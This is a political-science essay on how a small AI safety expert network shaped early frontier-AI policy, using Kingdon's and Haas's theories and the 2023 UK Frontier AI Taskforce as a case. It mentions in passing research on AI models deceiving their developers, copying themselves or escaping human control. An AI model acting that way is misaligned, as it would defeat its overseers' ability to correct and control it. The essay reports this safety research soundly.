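# Policy entrepreneurs and small expert networks in early AI safety policy

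## How a few people can change policy: the two theories

Policy entrepreneurs are people who use their time, reputation or money to turn a proposal they favour into policy, often by linking it to a problem at the right political moment. Political scientists have written about them since the 1980s, mostly in fields such as health, transport and the environment. In 2023 and 2024, a few dozen researchers, advisers, funders and campaigners took on this role in the new field of catastrophic risk from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at the time. They feared, for example, that such models might help someone build a biological weapon or might escape human control.

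OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within about a year, the British government had set up a taskforce to examine frontier models and hosted an international summit on their dangers at Bletchley Park, and President Biden had signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. A California bill with stricter duties followed early in 2024. Much of the content of these measures came from ideas that a small group, with no bloc of voters behind it, had prepared while few politicians were interested. But ChatGPT had startled politicians everywhere, and they might have done something similar without the group's help. Two theories from political science differ on how so few people could matter and on what evidence would show that they did.

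### Kingdon's streams and windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon asked why officials take up some subjects and neglect others that look just as serious. He based the book on 247 interviews he conducted in and around the federal government between 1976 and 1979, according to SuperSummary's study guide. Kingdon found three processes running side by side, each with its own participants and pace, rather than a single sequence in which officials notice a problem, look for solutions and pick the best. He called these processes streams.

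The problem stream consists of conditions that people have come to see as the government's business. Many bad conditions never enter it. Those that do have usually drawn attention through a worsening statistic, a disaster or complaints about an existing programme. In the policy stream, specialists in universities, agencies, think tanks and legislators' offices suggest proposals, criticise them and revise them, sometimes for decades. Proposals survive if they look workable, fit the specialists' values and seem affordable and likely to win a vote. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of administration, the public mood and pressure from organised interests.

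A policy window opens when, at the same time, officials are paying attention to a problem, someone has a workable solution, and politicians have a reason to adopt it. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) argue that the solution may have to exist before the problem becomes urgent, because attention often shifts suddenly to another subject before officials can develop options from scratch. They add that most windows close before anyone has used them. Officials may feel that they have dealt with the problem, or may have tried, failed and become unwilling to try again. The alarming event may fade from attention, or a sympathetic minister may change jobs. Rushing to use a window is also risky. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), a review of this literature, notes that a window can close before a solution has enough evidence behind it.

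A policy entrepreneur's job is to join the streams. Kingdon describes policy entrepreneurs as "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas" (quoted in Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*). They can work inside or outside government. They keep a proposal ready, get specialists and officials used to it, attach it to whatever problem has just become pressing, and find a politician who stands to gain. Their influence on the result depends on the setting. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2017) likens those in large political systems to surfers waiting for a wave they cannot make. In smaller systems, they have some power to shape the conditions themselves.

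The deregulation of American airlines shows the sequence. For four decades a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Economists had long argued that this kept fares high, and they could point to airlines that flew only within California, which escaped the board's control and charged much less. The proposal to scrap the controls was ready before there was much demand for it. The problem came with the inflation of the 1970s. Senator Edward Kennedy, who wanted a consumer cause, held hearings in 1975, which the law professor Stephen Breyer organised. President Carter, who also wanted lower prices and less regulation, put Alfred Kahn, an economist who favoured competition, in charge of the board in 1977. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act the following year. Breyer and Kahn had connected inflation to an older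 case for competition while powerful politicians were receptive. Success in one field can also open a window in the next, which Kingdon called spillover. For example, Congress loosened trucking regulation in 1980.

### Haas and the authority of experts

Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, argued that states often do not know their own interests on technical subjects and learn them from experts. Theories of international relations had commonly assumed that states know their interests. The experts who matter most form what Haas called an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised competence in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers can use.

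Members of such a community share four things. They hold the same values, which give them a reason to act. They hold the same beliefs about what causes the problem and which policies would change it. They agree on how to test a claim, by standards internal to their field. And they have a common policy enterprise, a set of practices aimed at a set of problems, which they pursue in the conviction that human welfare will improve. Doctors and epidemiologists who campaigned against smoking would be a familiar example. They wanted to prevent avoidable deaths, believed that cigarettes caused lung cancer, trusted the same kinds of population studies, and pressed for taxes and warnings.

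The members of an epistemic community share values, causal beliefs, methods and a policy aim. An interest group or a social movement may share values without agreeing on causes. A profession shares methods and causal approaches but not necessarily a policy aim. Economists as a whole don't have one, though a school of development economists might. Haas also offers a behavioural test, in which members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if anomalies undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. In disputes over whaling, this test distinguished the scientists who studied whales from both the industry's managers and the environmentalists who lobbied against them. The test is demanding, and it is hard to apply to people whose central beliefs concern events that have not yet happened.

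Politicians turn to these communities when they are uncertain, which for Haas means lacking adequate information about their situation or the general knowledge to judge the likely results of a course of action. They often notice their uncertainty only after a shock, when they may not know who their allies are or which position will keep them in power, and the usual procedures may stop working. Experts can then explain causes and likely results, trace links to other issues, help a government work out what it wants, and draft the policy. They also narrow the choice by ruling out some options, and Haas quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider on how much that matters: "The definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power."

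Haas recognizes that a leader may consult experts to justify a decision already made, to delay a decision, or to have someone to blame if things go wrong. Even then, the experts sometimes take the policy in a direction the leader had not planned. The theory concerns experts' political influence and does not assume that they are right, since what they agree on may be false. Haas also discusses critics who object that handing decisions to a specialist elite shuts the public out, and that favoring one discipline can lead to bad decisions because it neglects knowledge from other fields.

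There are also empirical doubts. Haas concedes that earlier studies found scientists had only a slight and temporary effect on American policy, and that politics tends to settle the question when experts split into factions. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticizes later research for focusing too much on groups of scientists and single cases, which makes it difficult to say when expert networks fail. It is also unclear how united a community has to be. Adler (1992) found that the American arms controllers whose ideas gave rise to the limits on anti-ballistic missiles were several factions with some common ground.

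### Skill and timing, or knowledge

Kingdon explains policy change by the skill and timing of individuals, while Haas explains it by what a group knows, or what others believe it knows. The theories differ because they assume politicians face different difficulties. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe Kingdon's framework as a theory of ambiguity, in which there is more than one way of thinking about the same problem. More information will not settle whether AI is mainly a question of national security, jobs or consumer protection, so somebody has to win that argument. In Haas's account, politicians don't know enough about the problem and want more information.

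Haas insisted that members of an epistemic community are "not merely policy entrepreneurs", because shared values and causal beliefs limit what they will recommend, even when a different answer would please a minister or advance a career. Haas also criticised the wider literature on small policy networks, in which he included Kingdon's book, for describing such networks without examining their members' common beliefs or measuring their effect. The criticism is fair, but Kingdon's windows explain why a government listens in one year and not in another, which shared beliefs do not explain.

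In practice the same person can fit both descriptions. To judge which fits better, it helps to know whether a proposal changed when the evidence did, whether its backers attached it to one problem after another, and whether officials sought out the experts or the experts sought out the officials. Haas sets out a laborious procedure for testing whether a community of experts caused a policy decision, and by its standard their presence in the discussions proves little. The researcher identifies the members and their beliefs, traces what they did and whom they reached, and asks which credible alternatives their influence closed off and what else might explain the decision. A robust study also compares governments that had such a community with governments that did not, and looks at policy before and after its members were active.

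### What makes influence last

In Kingdon's theory, a policy window is a temporary chance to get a measure adopted, and the entrepreneur's advantage lies largely in timing. The alignment of the streams in 2023 would not by itself protect a measure in 2025, after an election had changed the politics stream and news coverage had shifted to another problem.

Haas expects experts' influence to last longer if they gain posts in ministries, regulators and international secretariats, where they can build their views into the routine of government. Once in place, a group tends to stay until a later crisis calls its advice into question. But Haas also reports earlier research which found that alliances between officials of different governments weakened as an issue became politically prominent, so experts may do best on subjects that politicians are happy to leave to them.

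Neither theory deals much with the people a policy affects once it is in force. Eric Patashnik studied them in *Reforms at Risk* (2008), which follows American reforms after their enactment to explain why some endured while others eroded. He argues that durable reforms break up the old arrangement of interests and create new groups with a stake in the change. Airline deregulation did so. Patashnik and Zelizer point out in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that the 1978 Act provided for the abolition of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had shielded the industry from competition. By contrast, the Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many special tax breaks but left the rules for passing tax bills unchanged, and lobbyists soon won new breaks.

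Many cases fall in between. One is the Clinton administration's overhaul of government purchasing, which Steve Kelman led. His *How to sustain reforms* (2008) summarises Patashnik's assessment that the reformers won over career staff and gained new supporters among technology suppliers, but that the old interest groups survived and members of Congress still had a strong incentive to look for scandals.

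Reforms with thinly spread benefits are especially vulnerable to reversal. Patashnik and Zelizer explain that when a reform imposes large costs on an organised group but benefits each member of the public only slightly, public enthusiasm fades while the group prepares to challenge the reform again. Some such reforms last anyway, usually because they change institutions or because firms that provide services under them come to depend on that business. Rules against AI catastrophe look like an extreme case of this problem. Their benefit is that a disaster does not occur, so nobody can identify the people they protected, and the companies that bear the costs are few, rich and attentive. On this view, auditors, testing laboratories and insurers that would lose business without a safety rule might protect it better than the experts who wrote it.

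How a law is adopted also affects whether it lasts. Patashnik and Zelizer cite findings that Congress more often amends laws that passed against heavy opposition, and that a federal spending programme has about a one per cent chance of being terminated in each of its first ten years, which rises when the partisan make-up of Congress changes. They add that opponents can more easily dismiss a reform adopted in a crisis once the crisis has passed. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, observe that policy analysts, when they consider politics at all, usually ask whether a measure can pass and rarely whether it will build support or undermine itself afterwards.

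"Lasting influence" can mean at least four things, and it is easy to claim success under one meaning while failing under the others.

| What may last | Evidence that it has lasted | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | The legal duty is in force and officials apply it | Repeal, amendment or neglect |
| The organisation | The body keeps its budget, staff and powers | Closure, merger or a new mission under the old structure |
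| The agenda | Politicians still treat the problem as theirs to solve | Another problem, or another definition of the same one, displaces it |
| The people in post | Members of the original group, or people who share their beliefs, still hold positions with influence | Dismissal, resignation or a move to work without influence |

Kingdon's theory applies most directly to the agenda, Haas's to people and organisations, and Patashnik's to the rule. These can change separately. Airline deregulation lasted partly because the Civil Aeronautics Board had been abolished. In 1988 Congress added prescription drugs to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, but it repealed the law about a year later after an outcry over the premiums. The idea of covering drugs survived, and Congress returned to it in 2003. Patashnik and Zelizer cite a 1976 study by Herbert Kaufman, who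 found that when the American government closed an agency, its programmes usually moved to another part of the bureaucracy. A closed office is therefore weak evidence that a policy has ended, and an office that survives may have kept its staff and budget while its original purpose moved elsewhere.

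## Who was in the network, and was it an epistemic community?

Haas's procedure for judging experts' influence begins with a list of the members and their beliefs. For AI safety the list was short. Helen Toner, who worked for the foundation Open Philanthropy and then helped to start a research centre in Washington, has recalled a field of about 50 people. By 2022, according to a rough count, some 400 people worked full time on AI safety, only about 100 of them on policy and other non-technical subjects. The count leaves out many academics who did similar work under another name. The network consists of the people who dealt with governments, their funders, and the researchers they relied on.

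### Origins, money and ties to the companies

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2026) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine more capable than people might pursue its goals at humanity's expense. In 2016, the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned part of this worry into engineering questions, such as how to supervise a system whose work people cannot easily check. Recruits and money came largely from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. Many effective altruists are also longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the far future, which human extinction would eliminate. On *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, the researcher Shazeda Ahmed recalls that the movement's careers service, 80,000 Hours, recommended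 AI safety as important, tractable and neglected, and adds that nobody could call it neglected any longer.

Four organisations matter most for what followed. The Centre for the Governance of AI began at Oxford in 2018 and trained researchers in AI policy. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Toner helped to start, opened at Georgetown University in 2019 and wrote mainly for American national security officials. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, organised conferences and open letters. The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, was the newest and combined technical research with advocacy. The wider network included older academic groups at Oxford and Cambridge, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, and small laboratories that studied how AI systems might deceive or escape their operators.

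Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), whose main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* puts Open Philanthropy's spending on safety research at $336 million, citing a 2023 forum post. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried created a second large source, the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed with his exchange that November. Some effective altruists took the collapse as a warning about themselves. *It's been a rough few months, hasn't it?*, a post from within effective altruism, describes the movement as homogeneous, hierarchical and insular, and notes that hardly anyone associated with the fund had foreseen the danger to it.

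The network also had friends, colleagues and investments in the companies it worried about. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and gained a seat on its board, and Toner sat on the same board from 2021 until November 2023. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was an early investor in Anthropic. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed the philosopher Émile Torres, who spent ten years in these circles before becoming a critic. Torres holds that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of the same ideas as AI safety, and that without those ideas hardly anyone would be trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. That is probably too strong, since the potential profits would have attracted others. These ties gave the network early knowledge of what the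 companies were building, but also made its independence hard to prove.

### The two statements of 2023

Open letters were an established practice in the field. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, counts more than 8,000 signatures on a letter that followed a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. That same year, 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed another letter, on autonomous weapons. The two statements of 2023 came out after ChatGPT had caught politicians' attention.

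The Future of Life Institute dated its letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked every laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Elon Musk and two leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed it, and tens of thousands of people eventually added their names, but no major laboratory stopped. The letter also contained a less famous list of measures for policymakers, including outside audits, oversight of large pools of computing power, legal liability and public money for safety research. Several later appeared in laws and government programmes, although people inside and outside the network had proposed most of them before the letter.

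The letter drew two kinds of criticism within days. Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* on 29 March that a pause was not enough and that the world should shut down advanced AI development altogether. On 31 March Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, researchers whose work the letter had cited, objected that it focused on imagined dangers while companies were already causing harm.

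On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a statement that avoided these quarrels by proposing no policy. It read, in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and it ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Bengio and Hinton were two of the three scientists who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the methods behind modern AI. The third, Yann LeCun, thought the fear was misplaced.

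A minister who endorsed the March letter would have had to halt an industry. The May statement was easier to endorse because it committed a government to nothing specific, and the minister was protected from ridicule because the field's most decorated scientists and the companies themselves had already endorsed it. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public judges extreme risks, reports that the question of AI and human survival had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before the Bletchley Park summit that November. This sequence is consistent with the view that the statements helped the experts reach policymakers. It is equally consistent with the account in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), which credits the release of ChatGPT with moving the subject from films into serious debate "practically overnight".

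### Two attempts to apply the concept

Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton called the network the "AI safety epistemic community" in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). Ahmed told Hendrix that they began the work in 2022 because Bankman-Fried's money seemed likely to spread the ideas of a small, close-knit group much further. They first studied the FTX Future Fund's grants, then 80,000 Hours and its job listings. A companion project asked people working on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, what they did each day and how they could tell whether their work was succeeding.

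Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, lists the four activities that Ahmed and colleagues examined. Career advice and web forums bring in students and let members publish quickly, without peer review. Forecasting supplies dates and probabilities that members reason from. Safety research puts the community's worry about AI in technical terms, and prize competitions draw outsiders to questions the community has chosen. Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another, and that members now in companies, universities and policy organisations will keep the community's ideas in circulation. Haas expected experts to gain lasting influence in much the same way.

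The study explains well how the community reproduces itself. It is weaker as a test of Haas, because its definition of an epistemic community requires shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge but no agreement on causes or on policy. It also doesn't trace any particular government decision back to the members. Ahmed acknowledges that the study's starting point, a list of grants, will overstate the membership, because some computer science professors took Future Fund money to buy themselves out of a term's teaching and never looked into the ideas behind it.

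Belfield, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and so belonged to the network, had drawn a much wider circle four years earlier. His "AI community" took in company engineers, academics, graduate students and campaigners. He credited it with helping to put autonomous weapons on the agenda of United Nations arms talks, and with Google's decision in 2018 not to renew a Pentagon contract after some 3,000 employees had protested. He then checked it against five conditions from Cross's work on when experts persuade governments:

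- The issue is uncertain and prominent.
- The experts have access to decision-makers.
- The subject is technical, with respected data.
- They get in early, or while the questions are still technocratic.
- They are more credible and more united than their opponents.

Belfield thought all five broadly held in 2020 but expected the subject to lose its novelty and become more partisan. "The window of influence may be shrinking", he wrote, though he allowed that new technical breakthroughs could keep creating new policy problems, as ChatGPT later did. He was also right to doubt whether the community would stay united. He had listed the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute, which work on discrimination and corporate power, alongside OpenAI and the safety researchers at Berkeley as creations of one community. By 2023 many people at the League and AI Now saw the safety network as a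 rival.

AI researchers as a whole therefore had the recognised expertise that Haas requires, but they had no common aim. The safety network came closer to having one, but it relied on the people who signed its statements for much of its scientific authority.

### Haas's four features

The network comes closest to meeting the definition of an epistemic community on shared values. Its members wanted to prevent deaths on an enormous scale and thought this was worth a career, though they reached that view in different ways. Ahmed told Overthink that most interviewees were earnest but that some were neither effective altruists nor longtermists. He also remembers people who wore the movement's branded clothing but said they only liked the company of its members.

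They also shared a rough account of causes, in which companies were racing to build systems whose behaviour they could not guarantee, and such a system might slip out of control or help somebody make a weapon. They disagreed about how soon this might happen and how likely it was. Toner told Obsolete, in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, that people across the AI world had once expected AGI in many decades and now mostly expected it within a few years to 20 years. *AI discourse analyzed*, an informal study of about 740 Twitter accounts, used an AI model to summarise each account's views and then sorted them into five camps, two of which feared catastrophe. One, which the study labels the "pragmatic safety establishment", expected AGI within five to ten years and thought good engineering and institutions could handle it. The other consisted of people with a high "P(doom)", slang for a personal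 estimate of the chance of disaster. People in the first camp will ask for testing and standards, which people in the second may see as giving official approval to something disastrous.

Standards of evidence are the weakest of the four. No one can observe the frequency of an event that has never happened, so members relied on argument, on laboratory results that might or might not carry over to future systems, and on surveys of expert opinion. In July 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in the essay series *AI safety* that estimates of such an event's probability are too unreliable to inform policy. Müller and Spielkamp add that polling scientists about an unprecedented event yields personal judgements, which a calculation can then make look like data. The technical work has had problems too. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers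 and found that none cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations seriously. The sample is small and only one person coded it, but even its margin of error puts the share of papers citing such checks below about 28 per cent.

Haas requires only that a community's members share its tests, whether or not outsiders accept them. By that measure, the network had a common style, built on explicit probabilities, imagined scenarios and long online arguments. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that the field escaped academia's baggage by building its own intellectual world, but may also have lost some of academia's strengths. Some members evidently worried about herd thinking. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), who questioned safety researchers between March 2023 and February 2024, told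 them not to defer to others' opinions and asked what mistakes their community had made.

The network's members shared a policy direction but often disagreed about how far to go. Many could support tests for dangerous abilities and some government oversight of the largest models, but they disagreed about a pause and about whether to take jobs at AI companies. 80,000 Hours advertised such jobs as a way to reduce the risk, while others thought they helped cause it. According to Ahmed, the people who wanted to stop development altogether had comparatively little money. The field's boundaries were also unsettled. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) found that the obvious definition, research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, does not match how people in the field talk about it. One reader, commenting on *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, rejects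 the idea of a single movement with a single plan.

It is uncertain whether members would pass Haas's test by withdrawing if their causal beliefs failed. Ahmed wondered what people who expected AGI in three to five years would say when the time was up. When some forecasts had slipped a little, Toner answered that a large effort would be justified even if AGI were 30 years away. This is reasonable if the policy never depended on the exact date, but it also means that a missed forecast would change few minds. On balance, the policy researchers at the centre of the network were an epistemic community with contested standards of evidence. The wider group that signed the statements looks more like Adler's arms controllers, several factions with enough in common to act together for a while.

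### The rival experts and the charge of crowding out

Governments in 2023 could also call on AI ethics researchers, who study harm that has already occurred, such as hiring software that favours the kind of people a firm has hired before, or facial recognition that leads police to arrest the wrong person. Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji did some of the best-known work in this field. Because the experts were split, politicians could choose the advice they preferred.

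Roytburg and Miller measured the split in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 83 per cent of co-authorship links joined researchers in the same camp, and 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the camps. Still, half of the authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both camps.

The ethics researchers' main complaint is that talk of extinction exaggerates what the companies' products can do and distracts from the damage they are doing now. The same complaint appears in *Can Humanity Survive AI*, a magazine article for which both Buolamwini and Raji gave interviews. *Nature* took this side in a 2023 editorial. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a similar view from a House of Lords committee, which called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned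 against letting them distract policymakers, but accepted that it could not rule catastrophe out. Müller and Spielkamp base the charge on longtermist reasoning, in which even a small chance of extinction, multiplied by all the people who might ever live, outweighs any present injustice. They also think this reasoning suits the companies, since a distant catastrophe requires nothing of them today. However, the industry's fight against California's safety bill in 2024 suggests that concern about catastrophe can also lead to rules the companies don't want.

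Defenders of the network reply that the two concerns support each other. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that alarm about one danger from AI usually makes people more alert to the others. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) connects the two concerns by arguing that political and social damage from existing systems can weaken a society's ability to deal with larger threats.

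Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge that talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 of them American and 1,500 British. One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, a second read about present harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious these were.

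The extinction headlines raised concern about extinction by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which participants in every group thought more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, however, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The effect did not reappear in the third and largest experiment.

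This is good evidence against the claim that frightening headlines make ordinary readers forget present harms, at least in the minutes after reading them. But the participants were not ministers, officials or grant-makers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the finding leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The evidence that safety research crowds out ethics research is weak. Roytburg and Miller's sample contains slightly more papers purely on ethics than purely on safety, though they included conferences devoted to ethics. Whether safety work diverted money depends on what Open Philanthropy's donors would otherwise have paid for, and there is little reason to think it would have been work on biased algorithms. Crowding out is more plausible for government time, because a summit has a fixed agenda and a small team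 of officials can draft only so many rules in a year.

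## The UK Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023

In early 2023 the British government planned to regulate AI lightly and hoped to profit from it. Its white paper of 29 March proposed that existing regulators apply five general principles to the uses of AI in their own sectors. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that ministers accepted that models like ChatGPT might not fit this arrangement but thought it too early to act on them. By the end of October there was still no new law, but researchers in a £100 million taskforce inside the technology department were investigating whether such models could help build weapons or escape human control.

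### A plan for national capability

The taskforce began as industrial policy. Ministers first mentioned it in a foreign and defence policy review of 13 March, and on 24 April they announced its budget. The government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, gives the taskforce's purpose as "sovereign" national capability and wide adoption of large AI models. The money would pay for infrastructure and for AI in public services, with the first pilots due within six months. The plan also included safety, which the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called the greatest capability Britain could develop. Her reason was largely commercial, since businesses and the public would not adopt systems they distrusted.

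The Future of Life Institute's call for a pause came out nine days after the March review, so it cannot have prompted the taskforce. Part of the idea came from outside the safety network. The AI Council, an expert panel that had advised the government since 2019, had suggested a "proving ground" where researchers could try large models on public problems. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who had sat on the council, recalled in evidence for the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023) that he had pressed for AI projects with sponsors at the top of government.

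Matt Clifford had the clearest official role in designing the taskforce. He had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in people who want to start technology companies, and he chaired the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The April press release names him as adviser to Sunak and Donelan on the taskforce's development until they found a chair, but it does not specify which choices were his. In November, a House of Commons committee asked whether he had always meant to leave after the summit. Clifford replied, without mentioning his work on the taskforce, that he had only been the prime minister's representative for that event.

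The AI taskforce was modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020, in which the venture capitalist Kate Bingham led a small team that bought Covid vaccines before anyone knew which would work. It copied the main features: a chair from outside government, a mixture of officials and industry experts, and direct access to the prime minister. This structure suited AI because the civil service had almost no specialists in the subject and several departments had an interest in it. But the Vaccine Taskforce had billions of pounds to spend, and drug companies wanted its orders. The leading AI companies did not need £100 million from the British government, and the taskforce would soon want something from them that they had good reason to withhold.

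### The Downing Street meeting

TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes a May 2023 meeting between Sunak and three AI company heads, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. After a polite conversation about the economy, Sunak surprised them by raising the risks of AI. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told the magazine that he wanted to know why the three had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

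That description fits the Center for AI Safety's statement rather than the earlier letter calling for a pause, which none of them signed. But the Center published its statement on 30 May, and the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) dates the meeting to 24 May, so Sunak could not have been reacting to the published statement. He may have known of the text in advance, because the Center had to collect signatures before publishing and his guests were among the signatories. Or TIME's sources may have confused what Sunak asked at the meeting with the publicity a week later. The government's record does not show which explanation is right.

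It does show that Sunak and the company heads discussed "existential threats", alongside disinformation and national security, six days before the statement made headlines, so the published statement cannot have introduced Sunak to the subject. The network's ideas may still have reached him by other routes, including through the three executives.

According to TIME, Sunak also persuaded each of them at the meeting to let the government test new models before release. The joint statement from that day records only that the companies would work closely with the taskforce. Sunak made the promise public on 12 June, when he told a technology conference in London that the three companies would give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. Perhaps they agreed in principle in May and settled the wording afterwards. Accounts of the summit also differ slightly. TIME reports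 that Sunak invited the executives to it, while Ritchie and colleagues report that the executives argued at the meeting that Britain could lead one. Sunak announced the summit on 7 June.

### A new chair and a new purpose

In April, ministers promised to name a chair that summer. The post was still vacant when Sunak took up the issue of catastrophic risk, so he could change the taskforce's direction without creating a new body or finding new money.

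Ian Hogarth had founded the concert-listings company Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written an annual survey of AI research and business since 2018. He signed the letter calling for a pause. In April the *Financial Times* published his essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI", in which he warned against the rush to build AGI, though he had invested in some of the companies involved. "We are not powerless to slow down this race", he wrote (quoted in Ritchie and colleagues). The government announced his appointment to the Taskforce on 18 June.

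Hogarth's essay made his views clear to anyone in Downing Street looking for a chair, but there is no direct evidence that it got him the job. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* cites his business experience, his contacts and the annual survey, and mentions neither the essay nor the letter. It also shows how much the taskforce's purpose had changed in eight weeks. In April the money was mainly for public services, which the announcement mentions only in passing. The taskforce would now concentrate on safety research before the summit and help develop international "guardrails".

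Hogarth later told the Lords committee that he had been instructed to report to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and to quickly build a research team that could help them work out suitable guardrails. If so, Sunak and his advisers had decided on the new purpose before Hogarth arrived, and chose someone who already believed in it. This is Hogarth's own account, but the announcement of a safety summit eleven days before his appointment supports it.

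The influence of the advisers behind the decision is harder to assess. Donelan recruited Nitarshan Rajkumar, who interrupted a PhD in April to join her department as an AI policy adviser. The first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), as the body was by then called, credits him with a material influence on many of the government's efforts. Hogarth praised him in that report and named him again in the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), but did not say in either which decisions Rajkumar had changed. There is less evidence about Henry de Zoete, an entrepreneur and former Conservative adviser who advised Sunak on AI. Neither of the taskforce's 2023 reports mentions him, and TIME refers only to a small team inside Downing Street. His influence may have been large, but it can't be judged from these accounts.

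The evidence suggests that the government created the taskforce for its own economic reasons and that people in or near the network gave it a different purpose. In Kingdon's terms, ministers already had a solution, a fast-moving expert unit, and attached it to a new problem. The network's influence is easier to see in the taskforce's purpose and staff than in the decision to create it.

### Recruits, partners and displaced advisers

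When Hogarth arrived, the department employed about 1,500 civil servants and, by his account, only one frontier AI researcher, Rajkumar, who had three years' experience. Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years in the field. The total reached 50 on 7 September and, according to the second progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), 150 by 30 October. The measure is odd because one professor can count for as much as several younger researchers, and it doesn't reflect what any of them has discovered. In September Hogarth gave the Lords a plainer figure of ten people with real frontier expertise. Recruiting even that many was quick for a government department, given that candidates could, he said, earn ten times as much in the private sector.

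Yarin Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford, became research director while keeping his university post. Jade Leung came from OpenAI, where she had worked on AGI governance. The taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, had run Sunak's domestic private office, so the taskforce had access to No 10 through personal contacts as well as formal reporting. It had less financial freedom than the comparison with the Vaccine Taskforce implied. The usual Treasury controls applied to its spending, and the department's ministers answered for that spending in Parliament.

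On 7 September the government renamed the Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce and announced an advisory board. Its members included Yoshua Bengio, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser. The board linked fears about AI to biological weapons and cyberattacks, which the security services already considered their responsibility. This gave the network allies who had access to secret information and a permanent place in government.

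By the end of October the taskforce had 11 partner organisations. Several came from the network, including the Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research, ARC Evals and Apollo Research. ARC Evals tested whether models could copy themselves and survive without human help, and Apollo Research studied whether models might deceive their developers. Partners from outside the network included the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits and the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific.

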